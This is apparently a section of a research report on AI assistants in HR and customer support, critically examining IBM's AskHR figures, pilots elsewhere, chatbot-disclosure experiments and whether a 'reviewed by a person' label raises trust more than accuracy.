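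The researchers trained the small models on invented conversations, so they needed no real employee records. Because the system copies words instead of composing them, it is also harder for it to invent a figure. The researchers describe the design as confidential because the conversation is not sent to an external language model. However, they also use Claude, Anthropic's language model, to rewrite the questions in a warmer tone based on what the employee has just written, and to turn words like "tomorrow" into dates. The confidentiality claim can be true only if the company leaves those steps out or runs them on its own machines.

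In tests, the system got about 55% of individual details right, but it got every detail right only about 20% of the time. This matched or beat most of the alternatives tested, but the system still relies heavily on employees to catch its errors when they confirm the details. The paper does not describe a deployment.

### IBM's 94%

IBM has published the most figures on a working HR service. It launched its AI assistant, AskHR, in 2017, but hardly anyone used it. In 2018 the company closed its HR phone line and email address and withdrew dedicated HR support from 21,000 first-line managers overnight. IBM now reports 99% adoption among managers, who were left with few other ways to get HR support.

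IBM's head of HR, Nickle LaMoreaux, writes in *Embracing the future of HR by becoming an AI-first enterprise* that AskHR handled 11.5 million interactions in 2024 and that 94% of them were "contained", meaning that the employee was not passed on to an HR specialist. An employee who accepted a wrong answer, gave up or asked a colleague instead would also count as contained.

The meaning of the 94% figure changes as other pages repeat it. In IBM's *Transforming HR support with agentic AI*, it applies only to common questions. IBM's product page *AI for human resources (HR)* uses it for inquiries "resolved instantly". In the press, *IBM Replaced Hundreds of HR Workers With AI, According to Its CEO* (Shibu, 2025) describes AskHR as automating 94% of routine HR tasks.

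The meaning of the 6% figure also depends on whether an interaction is a message or a whole conversation. IBM reports about 2.1 million conversations a year, with five to six interactions in each, and IBM's *AskHR* uses "interaction" to mean a single message. If 6% of 11.5 million messages led to a handover, there would be 690,000 handovers, or about one for every three conversations. If IBM means 6% of conversations, there would be only 126,000. The published figures allow both readings, which differ more than fivefold in the amount of work left for people.

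IBM also credits AskHR with 75% fewer support tickets since 2016 and with helping to cut HR operating costs by 40% in four years. Some of the fall in tickets may come from closing the other channels. IBM simplified its rules as well, for example by merging more than 25 types of leave into one, which would reduce questions even without AI.

The figures for completed tasks are more convincing because they are easier to check. LaMoreaux told an HR conference that an employment letter now takes about 30 seconds instead of up to two days, according to HRM Asia's *IBM CHRO*. An employee can see at once whether the letter has arrived, but cannot tell from an answer about leave entitlement whether it is correct.

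### What IBM's people still do

AskHR sends its harder cases to specialists, whom IBM now organises by type of problem. A manager with a struggling employee may reach someone skilled at designing learning plans. IBM's accounts don't include waiting times or error rates for these cases. LaMoreaux says she needs more entry-level HR staff than before AskHR, partly to talk to employees who report a bad experience with it, but IBM's chief executive said that AI had taken over the work of several hundred HR employees. Both statements can be true if IBM cut other HR jobs.

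Employees' satisfaction score fell from +19 to −35 after the 2018 change and later rose to +74. IBM calls the score a net promoter score in one account and a customer satisfaction score in another, so it isn't clear what question employees answered. IBM attributes the recovery to automation, generative AI and faster access to a live expert. The rise therefore isn't evidence that employees are happier without human support.

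People also had to rewrite the policies. In UNLEASH's *IBM* (2026), Jon Lester, who runs HR technology at IBM, says the language model could at first take in only half of the company's 7,000 policies. IBM made a template that every policy document must follow and divided the content into 27 subject areas. After testing two chatbots, a team at a British ministry concluded that a chatbot is only useful if it has the answers people need, so the team brought in a content designer (DLUHC, 2023).

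### Other employers have projections and pilots

Much less has been published about four other services. The CHRO Association, a body for heads of HR, has a case study of Microsoft's internal assistant. DSIT's *Ask Ops Chatbot* is the British government's official record of a tool for its own staff. Duke Today's *Pilot Launched for New Duke HR Chatbot* (2026) and Waters's *Enhancing Support Through an HR Chatbot* (2026) describe projects at two American universities.

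| Service | Reported share or saving | Where the figure comes from | Cases the software can't settle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 31% fewer support tickets, HR and IT together | The company's own count | A ticket or a live support agent |
| UK government | 90% of common questions | The operations team's belief before launch | The employee rephrases or reads the source |
| Duke University | No results yet | Pilot announced in May 2026 | Professional HR advice |
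| University of South Carolina | 25% fewer emails | A projection before launch | HR staff |

Only Microsoft's figure reports an actual result, and it measures tickets rather than correct answers. Microsoft also claims a 25% increase in the accuracy of HR answers, which could be relative or in percentage points. More usefully, employers can set Microsoft's tool to pass sensitive topics to a person, and HR can mark certain texts as official answers.

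At Duke and in the UK project, employees check the answers themselves. Duke Human Resources warns that answers may be wrong or incomplete, that users must confirm them before acting, and that they don't override the actual policies. The UK tool lists its sources so that staff can open them. This helps, but an employee who doesn't know the rules will find it hard to notice that a newer document has replaced the one quoted.

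The South Carolina figures also show that a small HR service may have little staff time to save. The projected cut is 64 emails a month across three teams, or about 102 hours a year at eight minutes each. If each of the project's nine team members spends 12 hours on it, the total is slightly more than the first year's saving. The chatbot may still be worthwhile for employees who want an answer at night.

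Public services for citizens have gone further in testing. Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes two British pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked 26,000 questions, and the team measured accuracy, safety and trust. The Canadian Digital Service (2025) used both expert evaluation and AI scoring in its own trial, and blocked personal information. An HR service can copy the evaluation methods more easily than the block on personal information, because it often needs personal details to pick the right rule. Duke's chatbot, for instance, uses the employee's work location and benefit status.

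### Canada's pay backlog

Canada has used AI to help staff correct pay, which is closer to draft review than to a chatbot. Its federal payroll system, Phoenix, left hundreds of thousands of unresolved transactions. Glass (2025) reports in *PSPC using an AI bot named 'Ava'* that pay staff had trained an AI assistant for a year, and that the government then assigned it 160,000 cases to clear in 15 months, or more than 10,000 a month. According to iNFOnews, it had processed about 4,300 cases in several months of testing, with the help of 30 staff.

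An official told a parliamentary committee that the tool was bringing "30% efficiency" (openparliament.ca), but it isn't clear what this measured. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts* (2026) reports that the backlog has fallen by 65%, or 412,000 transactions, since January 2018. But much of that period came before the AI assistant, and the department also hired more staff and began to process similar cases in bulk. The total therefore can't show how much the AI contributed or how many errors the staff caught.

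### Which customer-support findings carry over?

None of the three large field studies of drafting tools covered HR staff, so applying their results to HR is a matter of judgement. The gains for newcomers at the software company probably carry over, because HR newcomers also lack knowledge that a draft can supply. The way that tool learned is a bigger problem, because it picked up the habits of the best support agents, and in HR an excellent reply about leave in Germany would be wrong in Austria. The training data for an HR tool would need to record which country and contract each reply was for.

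The findings on reviewers should also apply to HR, because a draft influences people whether it concerns a refund or a pension. But an HR desk with a day to answer could give its reviewers the policy and several minutes to read it, as the HR experiment with hallucinated drafts did.

Methods that need large numbers of cases will often not transfer to HR help services. T-Tech collected 40,000 corrections in a week. Duke's HR department gets 4,000 to 5,000 calls a month, so even if every call produced a correction, it would need about nine months to collect as many. It would also have to divide them by topic and type of employee. Testing whether a human check can safely be removed is just as hard. The test worked out earlier for T-Tech needs 6,900 scored cases in each group, and the three South Carolina teams, with about 253 emails a month, would need more than four years to collect enough for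 both groups. A small desk will have to rely on experts who read individual answers.

The cost of errors helps justify that reading. Suppose an HR specialist earning $50 an hour takes five minutes to check an answer, at a cost of $4.17. If 5% of answers are wrong and the specialist catches 80% of those, checking saves money once an uncaught error costs more than about $104 (ignoring any correct answers the specialist makes wrong). A wrong promise about paid leave easily costs more than that, while a wrong link to the payslip page wastes a few minutes. So it makes sense to let the software answer questions about where to find things and have a person approve answers about pay, entitlements and deadlines. To protect privacy, it also makes sense to have few reviewers and choose people who are already allowed to see the records.

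The usual measures of quality in customer support transfer least well to HR, because ratings and repeat contact within three days both miss errors that appear only on a later payslip or in a dispute a year later. An HR service could instead keep a sample of its answers about pay and leave, compare them after a few months with what payroll paid, and trace each later correction back to the answer the employee received.

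## Do customers and employees trust the service more when a human is involved?

An employee who asks about her pay has to decide whether to act on the answer before she can learn from a payroll correction whether it was right. What she knows about the people behind the service may affect that decision.

Ines could learn about those people in several ways. In the chat window, she may see a note that an AI assistant wrote the answer, followed by an assurance that someone in HR checked it. She may see a button for reaching a person, or the AI assistant may fail and transfer her to one. Any of these could change what she says about the service in a survey, what she does next, or both. Most of the evidence is about customers, and few studies measure both their opinions and their behaviour.

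### Telling callers that they are talking to a machine

The best-known result comes from sales calls. Luo and colleagues (2019), in *Frontiers*, studied more than 6,200 customers who were randomly assigned to get a call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that didn't disclose they were chatbots sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. Disclosing this before the conversation reduced purchases by more than 79.7%. Customers also kept those calls shorter and thought the chatbot was less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

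This is a large change in behaviour, but buying something during a sales call is different from relying on a support answer. A customer who declines a sales pitch may be making a good decision. Purchases fell less when customers learned later in the call that they were talking to a chatbot, which suits the seller but gives the customer less time to take it into account.

A later experiment found a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, worked with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. A voice chatbot called 11,000 drivers to offer them work. Some heard at the start that the caller was an AI. For others, the chatbot used interjections ("well", "super") and fillers ("so, um") to sound more human. These are the differences from a plain chatbot that did neither, from Xu and colleagues'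 online appendix:

| Version of the chatbot | Drivers who responded | Drivers interested in the order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Said it was an AI | −11.1 points | +0.8 points (not significant) |
| Interjections and fillers | +7.3 points | +13.3 points |
| Interjections and fillers, and said it was an AI | +1.8 points (not significant) | +15.0 points |

About 85% of drivers responded to the plain chatbot, so a fall of 11.1 points is substantial. But disclosure had no detectable effect on interest in the order (margin of error about ±3 points). Both estimates cover the same 10,703 drivers, so those who hung up apparently counted as not interested. If so, most of the drivers put off by disclosure would have turned the order down anyway, and the platform lost little from disclosure.

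*Making voice chatbots more effective by design*, a UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School article about the research, concludes that human-sounding speech helps about equally with or without disclosure. That is true for interest in orders. But disclosure still reduced responses by about 5.5 points when the chatbot sounded human (7.3 − 1.8), half as much as when it didn't.

These figures may understate the effect of clear disclosure. In the sample scripts, the chatbot introduces itself as an "AI customer service" and then calls itself "the dispatcher" in its next turn, so some drivers may have missed the first statement or thought a person had taken over. The experiment is also older than its publication date suggests, since the platform had already adopted the human-sounding version by December 2022.

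Drivers gave the human-sounding chatbot more information, which Xu and colleagues suggest shows that they trusted it more. Using behaviour as evidence instead of relying on a questionnaire is a strength. But if trust did rise, the drivers had no good reason for it, because saying "um" doesn't make a dispatcher more reliable.

Industry figures are harder to interpret. *Why AI Disclosure Could Make or Break Customer Trust* (Willing, 2025) reports that about 4% of callers abandon calls with a human agent, compared with nearly 25% for calls with an agent disclosed as AI. These calls differ in both who answers and what the caller knows, so we can't attribute the whole difference to disclosure. Some callers may hang up because the AI is slow or misunderstands them.

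Customers may dislike being told they are talking to a chatbot for reasons that have little to do with its accuracy. *More Than a Bot?* (Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2023) reviews earlier studies and cites a finding by Castelo and colleagues that customers rated disclosed chatbots lower because they saw them as a way to cut costs. But Castillo and colleagues found that customers felt fooled when they discovered an undisclosed chatbot later. Disclosure can also help a little by lowering expectations, which makes them easier to exceed. Some places, such as California, require disclosure by law.

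### Labels on written replies

Walton College's *Should Businesses Use AI to Respond to Online Reviews?* describes research in which consumers generally could not distinguish replies by ChatGPT-3.5 from those by service employees. Customers therefore depend on the company to tell them whether a person or an AI wrote a reply.

Customers can judge the same reply differently once they learn whether an AI or a person wrote it. In *When customers know it's AI*, Hao, Dong and colleagues (2025) had participants rate replies to complaints about food deliveries, first without knowing the author and again after learning whether it was an AI or a person. Participants considered the AI competent at routine problems. But when they learned that it had answered an emotionally charged complaint, they reacted badly because its sympathy now seemed fake. Participants more familiar with generative AI were more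 critical.

The complaints came from public pages on platforms such as Deliveroo and Meituan, so the participants were judging replies to other people's problems. Someone still waiting for a refund may care more about the money than about who apologised. Participants also rated the same reply twice, which gave them a strong hint about what the researchers expected to change. Showing the label to only one group would have avoided this.

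Still, the difference between routine and emotional messages is plausible, and it matters for HR. An employee who asks where to find a payslip probably doesn't mind an AI reply, but one who asks about leave after a death in the family may be hurt to learn that software wrote the condolences, even if the leave information is correct.

None of these experiments tests a label such as "reviewed by a person" in a live support service, although that is the kind of label a company using draft review would most like to use. Comparing "AI" with "human" doesn't show how customers would react to it. They might treat a reviewed answer like one from a person, or they might conclude that the company doesn't trust its own AI.

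### Telling customers that a colleague may step in

The closest test in a live service is a two-week field experiment that Gnewuch and colleagues ran at a multinational telecommunications company in February 2019. It covered 8,966 customers who chatted with "Lisa, an automated chatbot". If Lisa's confidence about what a customer wanted was above 95%, it sent a prepared answer. Otherwise the message went to a support agent, who could approve Lisa's suggestion, edit it or write a new reply. Agents stepped in during 60.8% of the chats. Before the experiment, the company had never told customers that agents were involved.

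A random half or so of the customers now read at the start that a human colleague would answer if Lisa didn't know. Independently of that, about half would get a notice if a support agent actually stepped in, while the others saw only that Lisa was looking for an answer. This produced four groups:

| What customers learned about staff | Words per customer message | Staff messages per chat | Staff response time per chat |
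| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 7.1 | 0.74 | 38 seconds |
| At the start, that a colleague might answer | 8.8 | 1.03 | 53 seconds |
| Only when a colleague stepped in | 7.2 | 1.02 | 54 seconds |
| Both | 8.9 | 1.26 | 63 seconds |

(Response time runs from the customer's message to the reply, so it includes some waiting.)

The researchers also read every chat, scored how far it had resolved the customer's problem, and found no significant difference between the groups. Customers who heard about the colleague at the start were more likely to ask for a person, and their messages were slightly more negative in tone. Gnewuch and colleagues estimate that telling customers about the colleague raised the cost of the staff's involvement by 38% to 70%.

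The company therefore paid for more staff time without resolving problems any better. The field data include no measure of trust or satisfaction, so customers may still have felt more confident. The negative tone doesn't rule this out, because people may complain more openly when they think a person is reading, or lose patience with a chatbot sooner when they know someone better is available.

Gnewuch and colleagues attribute the extra work to politeness. People who think a person may read their messages want to make a good impression, so they write "Hello, I just received my monthly bill, but it must be wrong" instead of "wrong bill". Lisa handled the longer messages less well, so more messages went to staff. A second experiment, conducted online, supported the first part of this explanation.

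But politeness can't be the main reason in every group. Customers who learned about the support agent only when one stepped in wrote messages of almost the same length as customers who never learned about the agent, yet staff sent them 38% more messages. The average length includes messages from before the handover, which hides some of the change. Perhaps people ask more questions once they know a person is there to answer.

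Today's language models handle full sentences well, so politeness should cause much less extra work now than in 2019. But if customers also write more because they have a person's attention, a better model won't remove that extra work.

The wording of the promise also matters, because a vague line about human support leaves people unsure whether anyone has looked at their own case. In a separate check, 120 people watched videos of such chats and rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they believed that a human had been involved. The average was 1.5 without any notice, 3.8 with the general promise at the start, and 6.2 with a notice when the colleague stepped in.

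### Reaching a person, and being passed to one

Surveys suggest that people like knowing they can reach a person, whether or not they intend to. Customer Experience Dive's *A clear path to a live agent grows trust in AI customer service* (2026) reports on a survey by Five9, which sells contact-centre software. Four in five consumers said they would use AI service tools if they had a clear path to a human, and 55% said they would trust AI in that situation. If both figures cover the same people, at least a quarter would use a service they don't trust, perhaps because being able to reach a person matters more to them than confidence in the AI's answer.

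These are predictions about a pleasant hypothetical service, and Five9 benefits if companies believe they need both AI and people. Customers behaved differently in the telecommunications chat, where 96.7% of chats contained no request for a person. But this doesn't show that customers were indifferent to having a person involved, because support agents were already answering many of them without being asked.

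Offering customers the option to reach a person costs a company little if few people use it. The company still needs someone to answer, because customers who press the button and end up in a long queue don't get the help they were promised.

What customers think after a transfer depends heavily on what happened before it. ITPro's *Your customers aren't keen on that customer service chatbot you introduced* cites a survey in which 88% of customers said that AI, alone or followed by a person, had resolved their issue, but only 22% said the experience made them prefer the company. The survey report attributes this to endless loops, blocked access to people and having to repeat information, and says that customers "resent wasted effort". That sounds reasonable, but the 22% is weak support for it, because customers may not come to prefer a company after an ordinary call with a person either. Most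 people only expect their problem to be solved.

Alibaba's second experiment gives better evidence on timing. In that experiment, human help worked much worse once the customer was upset. A company could learn more by randomising the transfer itself.

In such a test, one group of customers might get a person after the first failed answer and another after the third. Separately, half of the support agents could receive a summary of the chat, so their customers don't have to repeat the problem. The company could then compare waiting time, repeat contact and ratings. It should include customers who give up before the transfer, because the late group will look better than it is if its angriest customers aren't counted.

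Customers should also know when they have been transferred to a person. At the subscription company, some customers who came from a failed chatbot conversation thought a support agent's very quick reply was from another machine. A notice like the one in the telecommunications chat would probably have prevented this, but it would also have made more work for staff.

### What six employees wanted from an HR chatbot

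Evidence on employees is more limited. For their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, *Bridging Trust and Design of a Multi-Agent LLM-Based HR Chatbot*, Axetorn and Edholm (2025) interviewed six employees of a multinational company for about an hour each. They sorted the trust factors from these interviews into two groups. The technical factors were reliability, protection of personal data, bias, and differences between language models. The others were openness about how the system works and where it fails, training and encouragement to use it, and the security of outside suppliers.

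All six employees stressed reliability. One said that a single wrong answer about remaining holiday might put them off using the chatbot again. Two trusted answers more if they came with sources, and one of them would then rate their trust at 8 or 9 out of 10. Three wanted the company to be frank about possible mistakes, and one said that people can accept a system that is sometimes wrong if nobody claims it is always right.

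Two of the six saw little reason to use a chatbot because they could easily contact the HR partner assigned to them. Both suggested that the company could make direct contact less convenient. This would probably increase chatbot use, as it did at IBM, but employees would be relying on the chatbot because they had lost easy access to their HR partner.

The interviewees also worried that software might replace human contact, and thought people should challenge and revise its output. Axetorn and Edholm treated these themes as attitudes, not trust factors, and left them out of the rest of the project. As a result, the thesis doesn't show whether a human check would have made the employees trust the answers more.

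The design used a software check instead. In a two-day workshop, five AI experts advised that no answer is better than a wrong one. The students then built a prototype in which one language model writes an answer and another tests it with five yes-or-no questions, such as whether the policy supports the answer. After three failed attempts, the prototype tells the employee that it has no satisfactory answer. In five follow-up interviews, most people liked the prototype.

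The prototype used 14 invented policy documents and a public dataset of fictitious employees, so nobody risked losing leave by trusting a wrong answer. The thesis's industry supervisor chose the interviewees and may have favored colleagues interested in AI.

Six interviews can reveal a concern a designer hadn't thought of, such as the convenient HR partner, but not how common it is. Even if the company had picked six employees at random, finding two with the same view would be consistent with anything from 4% to 78% of the workforce sharing it.

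### When users correct the system themselves

Sometimes the "human in the loop" is the user, who marks answers as wrong or corrects them. Giving this feedback might make users trust the system more, because they have some control over it, or less, because they spend time on its mistakes.

*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on this question. In the first, 107 online workers reviewed 90 images in which a system had supposedly drawn boxes around human faces. Some only recorded whether each result was right, while others also deleted wrong boxes and drew missing ones. The researchers told some participants in each group that the system was learning from their feedback, but the system never changed and was right 80% of the time throughout.

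The results of this experiment are weaker than the paper's abstract, which states that giving feedback lowered both trust and perceived accuracy. Trust didn't differ significantly between the groups. For perceived accuracy, the paper reports a p-value of 0.050 and calls the difference not significant (the published test statistic corresponds to about 0.057). People who redrew the boxes thought, more than the others did, that the system had changed for the worse, but this difference was only just significant. The stronger claim comes from the researchers' earlier study. The new experiment doesn't independently confirm it, because two of its four groups reuse data from that study.

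The other two experiments, with 144 online workers and 94 students, used extracts from history and computer science textbooks. The system predicted each extract's subject and listed the five words that had most influenced the prediction. Some participants gave no feedback, some corrected the subject, and some also chose better words. Neither kind of feedback significantly affected trust or perceived accuracy.

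Every group in these two experiments thought the system became more accurate over time, while people in the face experiment thought it became less accurate. Its accuracy stayed at 80% in all three. People's opinions of a system can therefore improve or worsen as they use it, even when its quality doesn't change. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the results differed because a face is either there or not, while the choice of important words is partly a matter of opinion. That may be right, but the tasks also differed in length, material and difficulty.

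Users who correct the AI themselves see every mistake and spend time on it, whereas expert review removes mistakes before users see them, which makes the AI look better than it is. Support agents who edit drafts all day are more like the people who redrew the boxes than customers are.

This creates a problem if a company later stops reviewing the AI's drafts. Suppose employees have received good answers for a year because HR specialists corrected one draft in ten. If the company removes the specialists and nothing on the screen changes, employees will keep trusting the answers even though nobody is correcting the drafts anymore.

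### Can a promise of review raise trust more than it raises accuracy?

Trust is justified if it leads people to act on right answers and to question wrong ones. A label such as "checked by HR" might not create this kind of trust, even if it's true.

Suppose an AI assistant gets 10% of HR questions wrong, and half of the employees act on its answers without checking them elsewhere. Of every 100 employees who ask, 5 act on a wrong answer. The company then adds a human review that catches a quarter of the errors, which lowers the error rate to 7.5%. It also labels the answers as reviewed by a human, and the share of employees who act without checking rises to 80%. Now 6 of every 100 employees act on a wrong answer (80% of 7.5), even though the answers are more accurate.

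More generally, if reviewers catch a share *d* of the errors and don't spoil any right answers, more people will act on wrong answers whenever reliance grows by more than a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − *d*)

If review catches a quarter of the errors, this factor is 1.33, so reliance could safely grow from 50% to 67% at most. If it catches 80%, the factor is 5. Reliance can't grow fivefold from 50%, so no label could raise it enough to outweigh the benefit of the review. A label is therefore safest where the review is good. Staff at Alibaba used mismatched drafts almost as readily as matched ones, so a label on replies reviewed this way would greatly overstate how well they had been checked.

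The example also has a good side. The number of employees who act on a right answer without asking anyone else rises from 45 to 74. The label spares 29 people an unnecessary check and misleads one more. If an unnecessary check costs $10 of working time, the change is a net loss only if acting on a wrong answer costs more than $290, before counting the cost of the review. For questions about where to find a form, the label is probably worth having. For questions about parental leave, it may do more harm than good unless the review is much better. (The calculation assumes that employees are equally likely to act on right and wrong answers, which seems fair when they don't know the rules.)

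None of the studies above measures both sides of this calculation. The truck drivers responded more to a chatbot that said "um". In the experiment on supporting information, people who read an AI's explanations trusted the AI more but caught fewer of its errors. Both results make it plausible that reassuring features can raise trust without raising accuracy, but neither involves a promise of human review.

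Labelling who handles a request can also improve the service. *Two-sided Impacts of Identity Disclosure in e-Customer Service Platforms*, from Temple University's Fox School of Business, describes two field experiments in which customers who complained online could see who was handling their complaint. When staff knew that customers could see their identity, they responded faster and more effectively, and customers, with good reason, reported more trust and satisfaction. An HR reviewer whose name appears under an answer might likewise read it more carefully. But customers also preferred staff from the majority ethnic group, so showing a job title may be fairer than showing a name or photograph.

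To find out whether its own label is justified, a company could run two randomised comparisons without making a false promise to anyone:

1. Among unlabelled answers on low-risk topics, people review a random half. Experts who don't know which half is which then grade the answers, and the difference is the effect of the review on accuracy.
2. Among answers that people really have reviewed, a random half carry the label. The difference in what employees do next is the effect of the label on reliance.

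The company would record whether employees opened the source, contacted HR to confirm, or submitted a request that followed the answer. It could also run a short survey about trust, but the survey shouldn't replace these records. Most importantly, it would separate right answers from wrong ones. The label helps if it makes employees act more on right answers and no more on wrong ones. If it makes them act more on both equally, they are trusting the label instead of judging the answer, and its value depends on how many errors remain after review.

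A large company could run this test. If 7.5% of answers are wrong, detecting a rise in reliance on wrong answers from 50% to 80% would take about 520 graded answers with the label and 520 without. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 5,200 of each. The graders would also need to work quickly enough for the company to correct a wrong answer before it costs an employee money.

The label should also say how humans were involved. At SAP, experts wrote the reference answers and helped improve the prompt, so a company with a similar system could truthfully write "developed with our HR experts". Ines might still think this means someone had read her answer. A label such as "An HR specialist checked this answer against the Austrian leave policy on 3 March" would show her who checked what, and when. The company could use that label only if a specialist had actually checked her answer.
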